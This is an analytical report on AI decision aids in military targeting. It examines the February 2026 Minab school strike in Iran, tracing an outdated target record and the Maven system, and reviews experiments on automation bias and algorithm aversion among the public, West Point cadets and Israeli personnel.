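The people using Lavender may have had few chances to learn of its mistakes. According to TRT Haber's summary, the military recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after the software had marked them. If so, an error rate calculated from those records would be zero, whatever the true rate. The summary also says that the military had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of strikes. A better test would take a random sample of strikes on people Lavender had marked. Investigators who don't know the scores would then use family,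 employment and hospital records to establish who each target was.

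## The Minab school strike of February 2026: an outdated record and an expectation that software would catch it

Lavender's records went out of date partly because war changed how people in Gaza used their phones. Buildings change more slowly and usually in plain view, so records of their use should be much easier to keep correct. Yet the US military left its record of a school in southern Iran uncorrected for about nine years.

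On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most public knowledge of what went wrong comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

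### From naval compound to school

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances built to separate the school from the compound, apparently finished by 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the newspaper carried in September. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), relaying the New York Times, dates the barrier and the school's own entrance to 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. NPR (2026) reported that the school was less than 100 yards from the base's perimeter, and that a wall also separated a clinic from the base.

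In 2019 an American analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed that the site had changed and wrote remarks about it in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the remarks never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg story. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times had already reported that an analyst, who may well be the same one, thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

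The work of perceiving had therefore succeeded at least once, but the work of remembering failed because the observation went into a file that strike planners did not read.

The newspaper's summary describes a warning that the site had become a school, but the article itself mentions only remarks about changes, so it is unclear how explicit the analyst was. Even if someone had linked the two systems, a search for "school" would miss a note that used other words, for example one that mentioned only a new wall and a second gate. The lawyers' search for "accident" had the same problem.

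Officials working on the target reportedly used images that nobody had updated in seven years. Images from 2019 should have shown both the walls, which were up by 2017, and the pitch, which was there in 2018, so their reported age does not explain the error. Perhaps the images were older than reported, or not sharp enough. People may also have looked at them and seen what the record led them to expect. Someone who has just read "naval facility" could take a wall for extra security and rows marked on a yard for a parade ground.

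### Keeping a target database current

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for MIDB, the official American target database, which dates from the 1980s. It describes installations, forces and population centres around the world, and holds the target lists and the no-strike lists, which name places that forces should not attack.

Keeping one entry current takes several steps. A satellite or some other source has to supply new information about the site, and an analyst has to notice what has changed. DIA analysts are then supposed to compare the new information with other evidence, such as intercepts and reports from informants. Someone has to enter the conclusion in MIDB, often by hand. If a barracks has become a school, the building should move from the target list to the no-strike list. A command planning an attack should check the entry again before relying on it.

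At Minab the process stopped after the analyst noticed the change. People familiar with the systems told Bloomberg that at least two of the tools in which analysts record remarks on images have historically had no connection to MIDB. The Government Accountability Office had already reported in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Its planned replacement, MARS, will automate more of the work but is years late, and both systems are now in use. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, after the strike. According to Bloomberg, which reviewed the non-public text, the doctrine still treats MIDB as the authority and says that the many systems involved in targeting do not yet work together.

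Large updates to target data tend to come when a crisis makes a country important. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to correct it by hand. From 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, analysts set out to update several thousand outdated targets there. They needed new satellite images and other intelligence, and the critical entries alone took more than a year.

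Even a low rate of change produces many wrong entries if nobody updates them. Suppose that one military site in 200 passes to civilian use each year. After seven years, the share of entries that are wrong is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁷ ≈ 3.4%

A list of 1,000 targets would then include about 34 civilian sites. The real rate is not public and may be much lower, but a command that attacks a thousand places from old records should expect some of them to have changed.

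### The days before the attack

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first strike that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The IRGC navy was a high priority for Central Command, which ran the campaign. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Wall Street Journal report of more than 3,000 targets in the first days.

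That average describes the pace of the attack. Staff presumably chose most of the first day's targets beforehand and had longer than 86 seconds for each. But officials involved in the inquiry said the order also left less time to finalise the list.

The Minab site went into the Maven Smart System with its old classification as an IRGC facility, and was among the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing such lists and assessing how each target served the operation's objectives. With Maven, they did much of this work in several minutes.

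Nobody has said publicly which of Maven's functions recommended the school. The Decoder writes that Claude, the language model in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Defense One had reported that Claude does not directly recommend targets. Neither account shows that Claude selected the school.

The targeting doctrine includes a further, optional check called target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is still unclear whether the command used target vetting. If it did, the 2019 remarks would have helped only if a reviewer had known to look in the other tool.

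Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

Senior commanders may also have bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) attributes this claim to a CNN report from July. The Iranian state owns Press TV and has an interest in the story, so the summary needs confirmation from CNN's own sources or the Pentagon's report.

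If the claim is correct, it matters a great deal how many warnings the system gave and what they said. Commanders would have had little excuse for ignoring a warning that this particular building had probably changed. But suppose the system warned about every entry older than some limit, and all 1,000 entries in the example were seven years old. Every target would have had the same warning, and only about 3% of the warnings would have concerned a site that had become civilian. Commanders in a hurry would probably click past such warnings, although a list of entirely old entries is also a good reason to delay an attack.

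The Pentagon had previously employed more people to check what a building was used for. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams that map where civilians are, assess whether any are present at a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that US forces had improved their procedures in recent years by using such teams, relying on several intelligence sources and confirming that a target was a lawful military objective before approving a strike.

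Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut several of them by about 90%, to fewer than 20 staff in all, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were routine in recent years but never mandatory.

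At half an hour per target, one person would need 500 hours to review 1,000 targets, and ten people would need 50 hours each. Even the full team might therefore have had to focus on the sites it considered riskiest, and it might not have chosen one listed in MIDB as a naval facility. It is also unclear from Bloomberg's account whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

A narrower check would have been much quicker. Spending 15 minutes comparing each of 1,000 entries with a recent commercial image would take 250 hours, or about three working days for ten people. A person should be able to notice a painted playground in 15 minutes, though that is rarely long enough to establish what goes on inside a building.

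### The strike and the number of dead

The attack came on a Saturday morning, when the classrooms were full. The September Bloomberg investigation reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* concludes from video, satellite images and interviews that guided weapons struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring IRGC compound. The missiles therefore seem to have hit their planned target.

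Published death counts differ. In June, Bloomberg gave an estimate of nearly 200 dead, including 120 children; in September, it gave more than 150, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International and Iranian state media both give 168 dead. ARY News gives 168 students and 14 teachers, a total of 182, but it may have mistaken the total of 168 for the number of students.

Experts commissioned by the United Nations counted at least 178 civilians killed in two American strikes that day, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They attributed 22 of the deaths to the strike on a sports complex in the town of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 at Minab.

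Nobody has produced a final list of names that outsiders can check. Many of the figures come from Iranian officials or state media. When Amnesty International published its findings, it was still calling on Iran to admit independent monitors and restore internet access. Some counts may also include people who died elsewhere in the compound or later of their injuries. The figures for children vary less than the totals, so disagreement about which adults to include probably explains some of the difference.

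### What the evidence rests on

Some Pentagon staff realised within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible, according to the September investigation. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) notes that Reuters first reported on 5 March that a preliminary military inquiry had reached the same conclusion. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, then ordered a full investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. One person familiar with the inquiry said the general submitted the report in April.

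In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By mid-October the Pentagon had still not released the main report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says advisers to Hegseth intended to wait until after the congressional elections at the earliest, though the timing was not final. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but this might not help if the Pentagon never declares the report complete.

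| Claim | Evidence made public so far |
|---|---|
| The school was separate from the base by about 2017 | Commercial satellite images |
| An American Tomahawk hit the school | Missile fragments, the UN experts' findings, and unnamed officials |
| MIDB had known deficiencies but remained authoritative | A 2020 audit, and doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed |
| An analyst recorded changes in 2019, and later reviews left the entry alone | Unnamed people familiar with the inquiry |
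| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | A CNN report, relayed by Iranian state media |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale records | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |

The evidence about the missile comes from weapons analysts who examined fragments from the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Iran does not have Tomahawks. This physical evidence is much stronger than an anonymous remark about what someone expected of software.

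Press coverage can make the case for an AI failure look stronger than it is. Zee News and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* both report that the Pentagon's investigators found heavy reliance on AI, but both repeat a Bloomberg story that relied on anonymous officials, so the three articles together are no better evidence than Bloomberg's alone.

The officials may well be right. They were directly involved in the inquiry, and the June and September accounts agree on the main points. But those who opposed the staffing cuts have a reason to emphasise them, and anyone close to the planning might prefer an account that spreads the blame across many small failures, some involving software. If the full report were published, readers could see how much weight the investigators gave to each cause.

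### The UN mission's account

In September the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, reported that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission's findings are not legally binding. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door.

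The mission held that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, in The Straits Times, quotes the mission as writing that the United States was aware of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. This is a stronger claim than Bloomberg's sources made, but it could still fit their account, since a command that knows its records are old also knows that some may be wrong. If the warnings that CNN reported existed, they would be important evidence for the mission's view.

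Bloomberg's sources describe a fixed naval facility that stayed on the list because nobody corrected its entry. But according to the Straits Times, the mission says that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not verify it adequately. Both accounts could be true. If a recent report placed the commander somewhere in the compound, and the old record still treated the school as part of the compound, the report would have seemed to confirm the record. This is a guess, and the public accounts give no detail on how precise the intelligence was.

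The White House spokesperson, Anna Kelly, dismissed the Human Rights Council and said Iran's government was the only party to have committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) notes that, in the same report, the mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity for killings on a massive scale during its crackdown on protests.

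None of the American replies addressed how the school came to be on the target list. The administration has said that the United States does not target civilians. That could be true of its intentions and still leave open whether the target was verified. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

### Automation bias or bad records

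The argument that people trusted the software too much depends mainly on one claim by officials involved in the inquiry, who told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. But they added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

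Palantir's reply is compatible with what the officials said, because a program can do everything its makers intended while its users rely on it for something else. If Maven had no check for outdated records, the absence of a flag was no evidence that a record was current. Suppose again that 34 entries in 1,000 were wrong. A check that caught 80% of them would leave about 7 unflagged, so a planner who saw no flag would have some reason to worry less. Without a check, all 34 would remain unflagged, and the planner's screen might look the same.

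If staff skipped a check because Maven raised no flag, they made an extreme error of omission. The gauge monitor in Parasuraman's experiments caught most of the faults, whereas these staff may have relied on a warning that Maven was never built to give. Telling staff in training that Maven displayed MIDB's errors along with everything else might have prevented this with very little effort.

But the expectation caused harm only if those staff would otherwise have checked the record, and the officials have not said that they would have. The entry had been wrong for years before the attack, and several human reviews had not corrected it. A planning cell using paper maps would have taken the same label from the same database. If commanders did bypass warnings about outdated intelligence, they gave too little weight to a machine's correct output. That is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation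 bias, though it may simply have been haste.

A stronger argument is that automation contributed through speed. When staff spent hours on a list, they had more chances to open an image and question why it showed a football pitch. Condensing the work into minutes removed some of those chances, whether or not anyone trusted the result too much. It also made a list of a thousand targets easier to produce, while the time needed to check each one stayed the same. However, Maven didn't set the deadline, and commanders could have used the hours it saved to verify the targets.

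The outdated record seems the most important cause. A correct entry would probably have kept the school off the target list, however fast people worked and whatever they believed about Maven. Haste and the missing reviewers help explain why nobody caught the error in February. Automation bias may have made a check less likely, but the only evidence for it so far is anonymous statements about "some personnel", with no indication of how many there were or how it changed what they did.

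Having a person approve the strike offered little protection. The doctrine makes commanders responsible for deciding to attack and for distinguishing military from civilian objects, but an officer who relies on a wrong record can do both conscientiously and still approve a strike on a school. The officer needed evidence independent of the record, such as a current image, the 2019 remarks, or the findings of a colleague whose job was to look for civilians.

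Maven's logs could help measure the effect of trust in the software, if they record what users opened. Investigators could see whether staff looked at the image of the school and for how long, and whether they checked old entries less often after adopting Maven. Investigators could also compare staff who expected Maven to flag stale records with those who did not.

### The tools added afterwards

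After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, check for reasons to disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. In late June the Pentagon announced a project using AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. Some targeting experts favour checking entries automatically against public sources such as Google Maps and sending anything odd to a person, and Bloomberg reported that the project takes a similar approach.

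This is a sensible use of software. It can compare thousands of entries with other sources every night, and its checks stay just as thorough when they keep finding no discrepancies. A public map that labels a target as a school would be a very good reason to look again, but the software should not delete the target automatically, because an enemy could label a missile store as a school.

The tools, including any AI agents, can only compare information they can reach, so they depend on the systems being connected. If the analyst's remarks had stayed in an unlinked system, a program reading MIDB could not have found them, however good it was at understanding text.

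Suppose the new check catches 80% of outdated entries and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. With 34 outdated entries in 1,000, it would produce about 75 flags, 27 of them correct. Reviewing each flag for half an hour would take one person a working week. The 925 unflagged targets would still include about 7 civilian sites. If the staff kept vetting those targets as carefully as before, the tool would be a clear improvement. If they stopped because the software had found nothing, the result would depend on whether the old vetting had caught more than 80% of outdated entries.

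Before the strike, staff apparently believed in a check that did not exist. Now that one exists, their belief is more reasonable, which may make it harder to keep them from trusting the tool beyond its limits. The phrase "some anomalies" does not specify its hit rate. Palantir could run the tool on the records as they stood on 27 February, but its developers know about Minab, so flagging the school would prove little. A better test would have people outside the company choose sites elsewhere that changed from military to civilian use, then count how many the tool missed.

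## Experiments on identifying targets with machine advice

The claim that staff trusted Maven too much in the Minab case depends on what anonymous officials said about their colleagues. In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong and can count how often people follow it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran one of the founding experiments in 1999. Students flew a simple flight simulator and had to respond to events shown on their gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced these events. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always right but that the aid might not be. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it about 41% of the time (an omission error), compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students did it anyway about 65% of the time (a commission error).

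Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They showed students photographs of the countryside around Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, for less than a second each, and asked whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. In experiments published in 2002, the students expected an automated aid to do better than a human helper, but they mostly relied on themselves, and they neglected good advice from the machine more often than good advice from a person. Dzindolet proposed that people expect machines to be perfect, so they lose a lot of trust in a machine with each error they see. In 2003 her team found that students who had seen an aid make errors distrusted even a reliable one, unless someone explained why it might err. With an explanation they relied on it more, including when that reliance was unwarranted.

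Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people decide which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. One type of aid only organised the relevant information, while others recommended what to do. When the aids were right 80% of the time, their errors harmed people's decisions more if they made recommendations than if they only organised information. When the aids were right only 60% of the time, errors harmed decisions with every type of aid. The researchers advised that if designers cannot guarantee reliable recommendations, they should instead give users information they can inspect.

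So people can rely too much or too little on fairly similar machines. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Skitka's students had several things to do at once and an aid that did the watching for them, whereas Dzindolet's students only had to examine photographs and could form an opinion before they considered the aid's.

### Ten aircraft and a team member

These experiments used small groups, mostly of American students, but *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

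All respondents began with five practice aircraft, with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten test aircraft, five easier and five harder. Something in the picture partly hid the aircraft's features, and in the harder rounds it sometimes hid them completely.

After each answer, a "team member" offered its own identification, and the respondent could keep the first answer or change it. The team member was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, the text described it as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing and training, and its identification was right or wrong. These variations gave eight conditions, and in a ninth, respondents got no advice and no chance to change their answer. The computer assigned the conditions at random, apparently with equal chances, so the advice would have been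 wrong about half the time even when its source was described as well tested.

People changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. They followed a well-tested human most often, but if the adviser was still in training, they preferred the algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may think an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than an analyst even when both are still in training. People who had done well in practice changed their answer less often. After advice from AI, those who got all five practice aircraft right switched 18% of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time.

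Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. After advice from an algorithm, people at the bottom of the index switched their answers 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with some background in AI and fell to 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their view, complete beginners are averse to algorithms, people with a little knowledge trust them too much, and people who know a lot rely on them about as much as they should.

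The curve exists, but it is weak evidence for that interpretation. It counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a group that switches 25% of the time may be using the aid better than one that switches 16%. A more direct measure in an appendix shows that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI used its advice more accurately, rising from about 50% to nearly 70%. There were also very few people at the top of the curve, as only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly. The main statistical models, which also included practice scores, age and other factors, explained no more than about 2% of the variation in who switched.

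Horowitz and Kahn ran their experiment on the general public and later repeated it with future officers, who behaved differently. They had thought the public was a reasonable stand-in for the military because fairly junior personnel would be the ones identifying aircraft, and they saw no reason to expect such personnel to do it differently from the public.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, on the same ten aircraft. They emailed all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course and offered a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points for taking part. Of these, 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

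The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could check the answer against a guide. They counted it as automation bias when someone switched to a wrong answer that the algorithm had recommended, and as algorithm aversion when someone did not follow a correct recommendation. The public showed automation bias in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Aversion was much more common, at 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. The researchers concluded that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias doesn't make them less averse.

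The paper also gives a second pair of rates for automation bias, 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, predicted by a statistical model that includes only trials with wrong advice. Trials with correct advice shouldn't count, because nobody can wrongly follow correct advice. They make up about half of the total, so leaving them out roughly doubles the rates from the first pair. The model also adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but this seems to make little difference.

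The first pair of rates evidently includes all trials with AI advice, although Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials where the advice contradicted the first answer. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people with five easier rounds each should have received it about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 times. The published total is 1,592. For the cadets, the expected total is 524 and the published total is 516. Counting only advice that contradicted the first answer would roughly halve these totals, because advice that is right half the time disagrees with half of all answers, however accurate those answers are.

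This barely affects the comparison of automation bias, but it undermines the figures for aversion. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have had correct advice, and the paper counts 229 of these as aversion. If all 229 were real rejections of that advice, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 229 of the 258 trials, or 89%. Yet they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The count must therefore include many trials in which a cadet gave the right answer, saw the algorithm agree, and kept it, which means that even a perfect observer would score 50% for aversion.

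The table below shows how the rates change with the choice of trials. The two rows marked as estimates assume that exactly half of the advice was wrong. The second also assumes that people's first answers were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
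| As a share of trials with wrong advice (estimate) | 18% | 8% |
| As a share of trials where wrong advice contradicted a right answer (estimate) | 35% | 10% |
| Published "aversion", as a share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The last estimate is closest to what most people mean by automation bias, because it leaves out people who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm. It also shows a larger difference between the groups.

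The groups could likewise differ greatly in aversion despite their nearly identical figures. Suppose cadets with 77% accuracy receive correct advice 100 times and wrong advice 100 times. In 77 of the trials with correct advice, they already have the right answer. If they follow the algorithm in half of the other 23, the paper's method counts the 77 agreements and about 11 rejections as aversion, which is 44% of the 200 trials. A group from the public, whose practice accuracy was 52%, disagrees with the correct advice 48 times. If they follow it only a fifth of the time, the method gives 45%. These rates match the published ones, but in this example the cadets reject half of the correct advice that contradicts their answers and the public group rejects four-fifths.

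Other combinations would fit too, and the result is sensitive to small changes in how many trials happened to have correct advice. So this doesn't show that cadets are less averse than the public. But the 45% figures are not good evidence against Kahn and colleagues' prediction that they would be.

Kahn and colleagues also give two overall switching rates for each group. The public's rate is 23% in a summary table and 11.6% in the text, and the cadets' rate is 14% in the table and 6.5% in the text. The two figures again differ by a factor of about two, perhaps for a similar reason.

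### Why the cadets did better

The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is probably not due to chance, since the model's 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public). The cause of the difference is much less clear.

Defense One (2026) presents the result as a sign that West Point's efforts to teach cadets about AI seem to have worked. It describes the error as trusting a mistaken chatbot, though the experiment used no chatbot, only a sentence reporting an algorithm's conclusion. The cadets' scores on AI knowledge were nearly twice as high, and 33 of the 236 answered both questions correctly. But in the statistical model, neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who followed wrong advice. If knowledge of AI were the main reason for the difference, one would expect better-informed people within each group to make fewer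 of these errors. There may have been too few errors to detect this, but the paper doesn't claim to have proved that training was the cause.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to an algorithm that has "undergone extensive testing", and nothing in the experiment showed them that it was wrong half the time. The public did give the advice more weight than it deserved, but mostly because the experimenters had misled them about its accuracy.

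The difference between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five questions with two possible answers each measure skill poorly. Even if everyone in a group had been equally skilled, luck would have produced about two-thirds of the variation seen in the cadets' scores and four-fifths of that in the public's. Adjusting for these scores therefore removes only part of the effect of skill, and some of the remaining difference may be due to skill rather than West Point.

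The public sample also took the survey earlier, in 2022, when few people had used a language model. The cadets took it in May 2025, after more than two years of chatbots that confidently make things up. Among the public, more people agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets more disagreed than agreed, by 7 points. This difference could be due to military education, but it could equally be due to the survey dates.

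Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by pointing out that the aircraft task hasn't changed and doesn't depend on knowing anything about technology. This is true of identifying the aircraft, but the experiment measures how people react to an algorithm, and their opinion of algorithms may well have changed. The groups differ in other ways too. The cadets were 72% male and at one American academy, while the public sample was 43% male and came from nine countries. A survey of American students who were not cadets, taken in the same month, would have avoided many of these problems.

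One finding doesn't depend on comparing the groups. The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training, but it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The paper interprets this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is sensible to ask how well a source has been tested before relying on it, but the well-tested and in-training advisers were equally accurate in the experiment, so the cadets were responding only to the descriptions. If officers do the same, their army needs to describe its software honestly.

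The experiment could not test errors of omission. The algorithm gave an answer in every trial with AI, and participants could not revise their answers in trials without advice. No trial resembled the case of the launcher that the software didn't flag, or of the outdated record at Minab that staff reportedly expected Maven to catch. Given Skitka's 41% figure, this kind of error seems worth measuring in soldiers too.

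### Random advice about whom to kill

Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments in 2024 in which people followed bad advice far more often. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them photographs of civilians, including children, killed by drone strikes. Participants then saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which mark it had carried. A robot, either physically present or on a screen, agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

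The researchers told participants that the robot could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, participants still reversed their answer about 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

These rates cover only trials in which the machine disagreed, so they cannot fairly be compared with the cadets' 3.9%. Horowitz and Kahn's 23% covers all trials with advice. For trials with disagreement alone, it would be about 46%, provided that hardly anyone changed an answer the adviser agreed with. That is still lower than Holbrook's rates, but much closer.

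Holbrook's participants also had less evidence to judge from. They had to remember a mark that had been on the screen for a fraction of a second, and they could not see it by looking at the picture again. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the wings and tail with a guide. An analyst judging from a phone record whether a man belongs to Hamas is probably closer to Holbrook's participants, while one checking a box drawn around a truck in an image is closer to the cadets. If so, commanders could not learn much about systems like Lavender from low rates of automation bias in aircraft identification.

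### Israeli personnel and the human analyst

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on 2 July, describes two experiments in which researchers tested a detailed replica of a military targeting decision-support system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and less aversion when the system explained its recommendations. These findings seem to contradict the fear of automation bias. The security technologist Bruce Schneier drew attention to the study in August 2026 and reproduced its abstract in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026).

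The study appears to be by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* lists them as the investigators on a project that planned to put such scenarios to military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes an experiment with matching results, in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. Shereshevsky writes that giving participants more detail eliminated the gap, while the study's abstract reports only that explanations reduced aversion.

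This study was much larger than the West Point one, and its participants were people whose armed forces use such systems. It also varied how many civilians a strike might harm, which an aircraft quiz cannot do. Shereshevsky is right that legal scholars often assume, without citing evidence, that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine recommends.

But the experiment compares responses to two sources of advice and doesn't count mistakes. Approving fewer strikes when a machine recommends them is aversion in the usual sense only if the machine's recommendations are at least as good as the officers', which nobody can determine for an invented strike. If the real system is less reliable than an experienced officer, or participants have reason to think so, approving fewer of its targets is good judgement. Participants could also trust both sources far too much and still trust the human one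 slightly more.

The effect of explanations is similarly ambiguous. Someone who can see the evidence behind a recommendation may reject a bad target as well as accept a good one, and according to the abstract, people evaluated recommendations more thoughtfully. A commenter on Schneier's post says the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each scenario. Such data is more useful than a general assurance, but Dzindolet's students relied more on a bad aid after someone explained it to them, so a rise in approvals is not by itself an improvement. Testing whether explanations improve judgement would require scenarios in which some of the source data clearly contradicted the recommendation.

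Another commenter asked how to reconcile these results with the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza, and suggested that people may behave differently when they know they are being studied. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that each participant decided alone whether to approve a strike, whereas the officers using Lavender may have been following orders. An officer may prefer a human analyst's word and still follow the procedure. Kahn and colleagues similarly note at the end of their paper that standard procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, and that experiments with teams could test this.

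Shereshevsky calls for caution about a single study. He also worries that targeting software could lead to far more strikes even if officers trust it less than they trust human analysts. In his example, analysts identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while software produces 50 a day. Suppose officers approve 80% of the analysts' targets but only 60% of the software's. They would still approve almost 11,000 strikes a year on the software's targets, compared with 80 on the analysts'. Experiments on single decisions don't measure this effect, because each participant sees the same number of targets whether analysts or software proposed them.

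### Intelligence analysts with a search tool

In all the studies so far, people were given a finished answer, but much of an analyst's work is finding the information to answer a question. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested software for this part of the work. They gave 30 people 50 news articles about the April 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, which killed at least 86 people. In the scenario, a commander needed a briefing a few days after the attack.

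All 50 articles contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful. Another third mentioned the attack in passing, for example in stock market news, and the rest had nothing to do with it. Some articles were in Russian, Arabic or Persian. Participants had to answer the commander's questions in their own words and cite at least one article for each answer. Then they rated how likely various statements were to be true.

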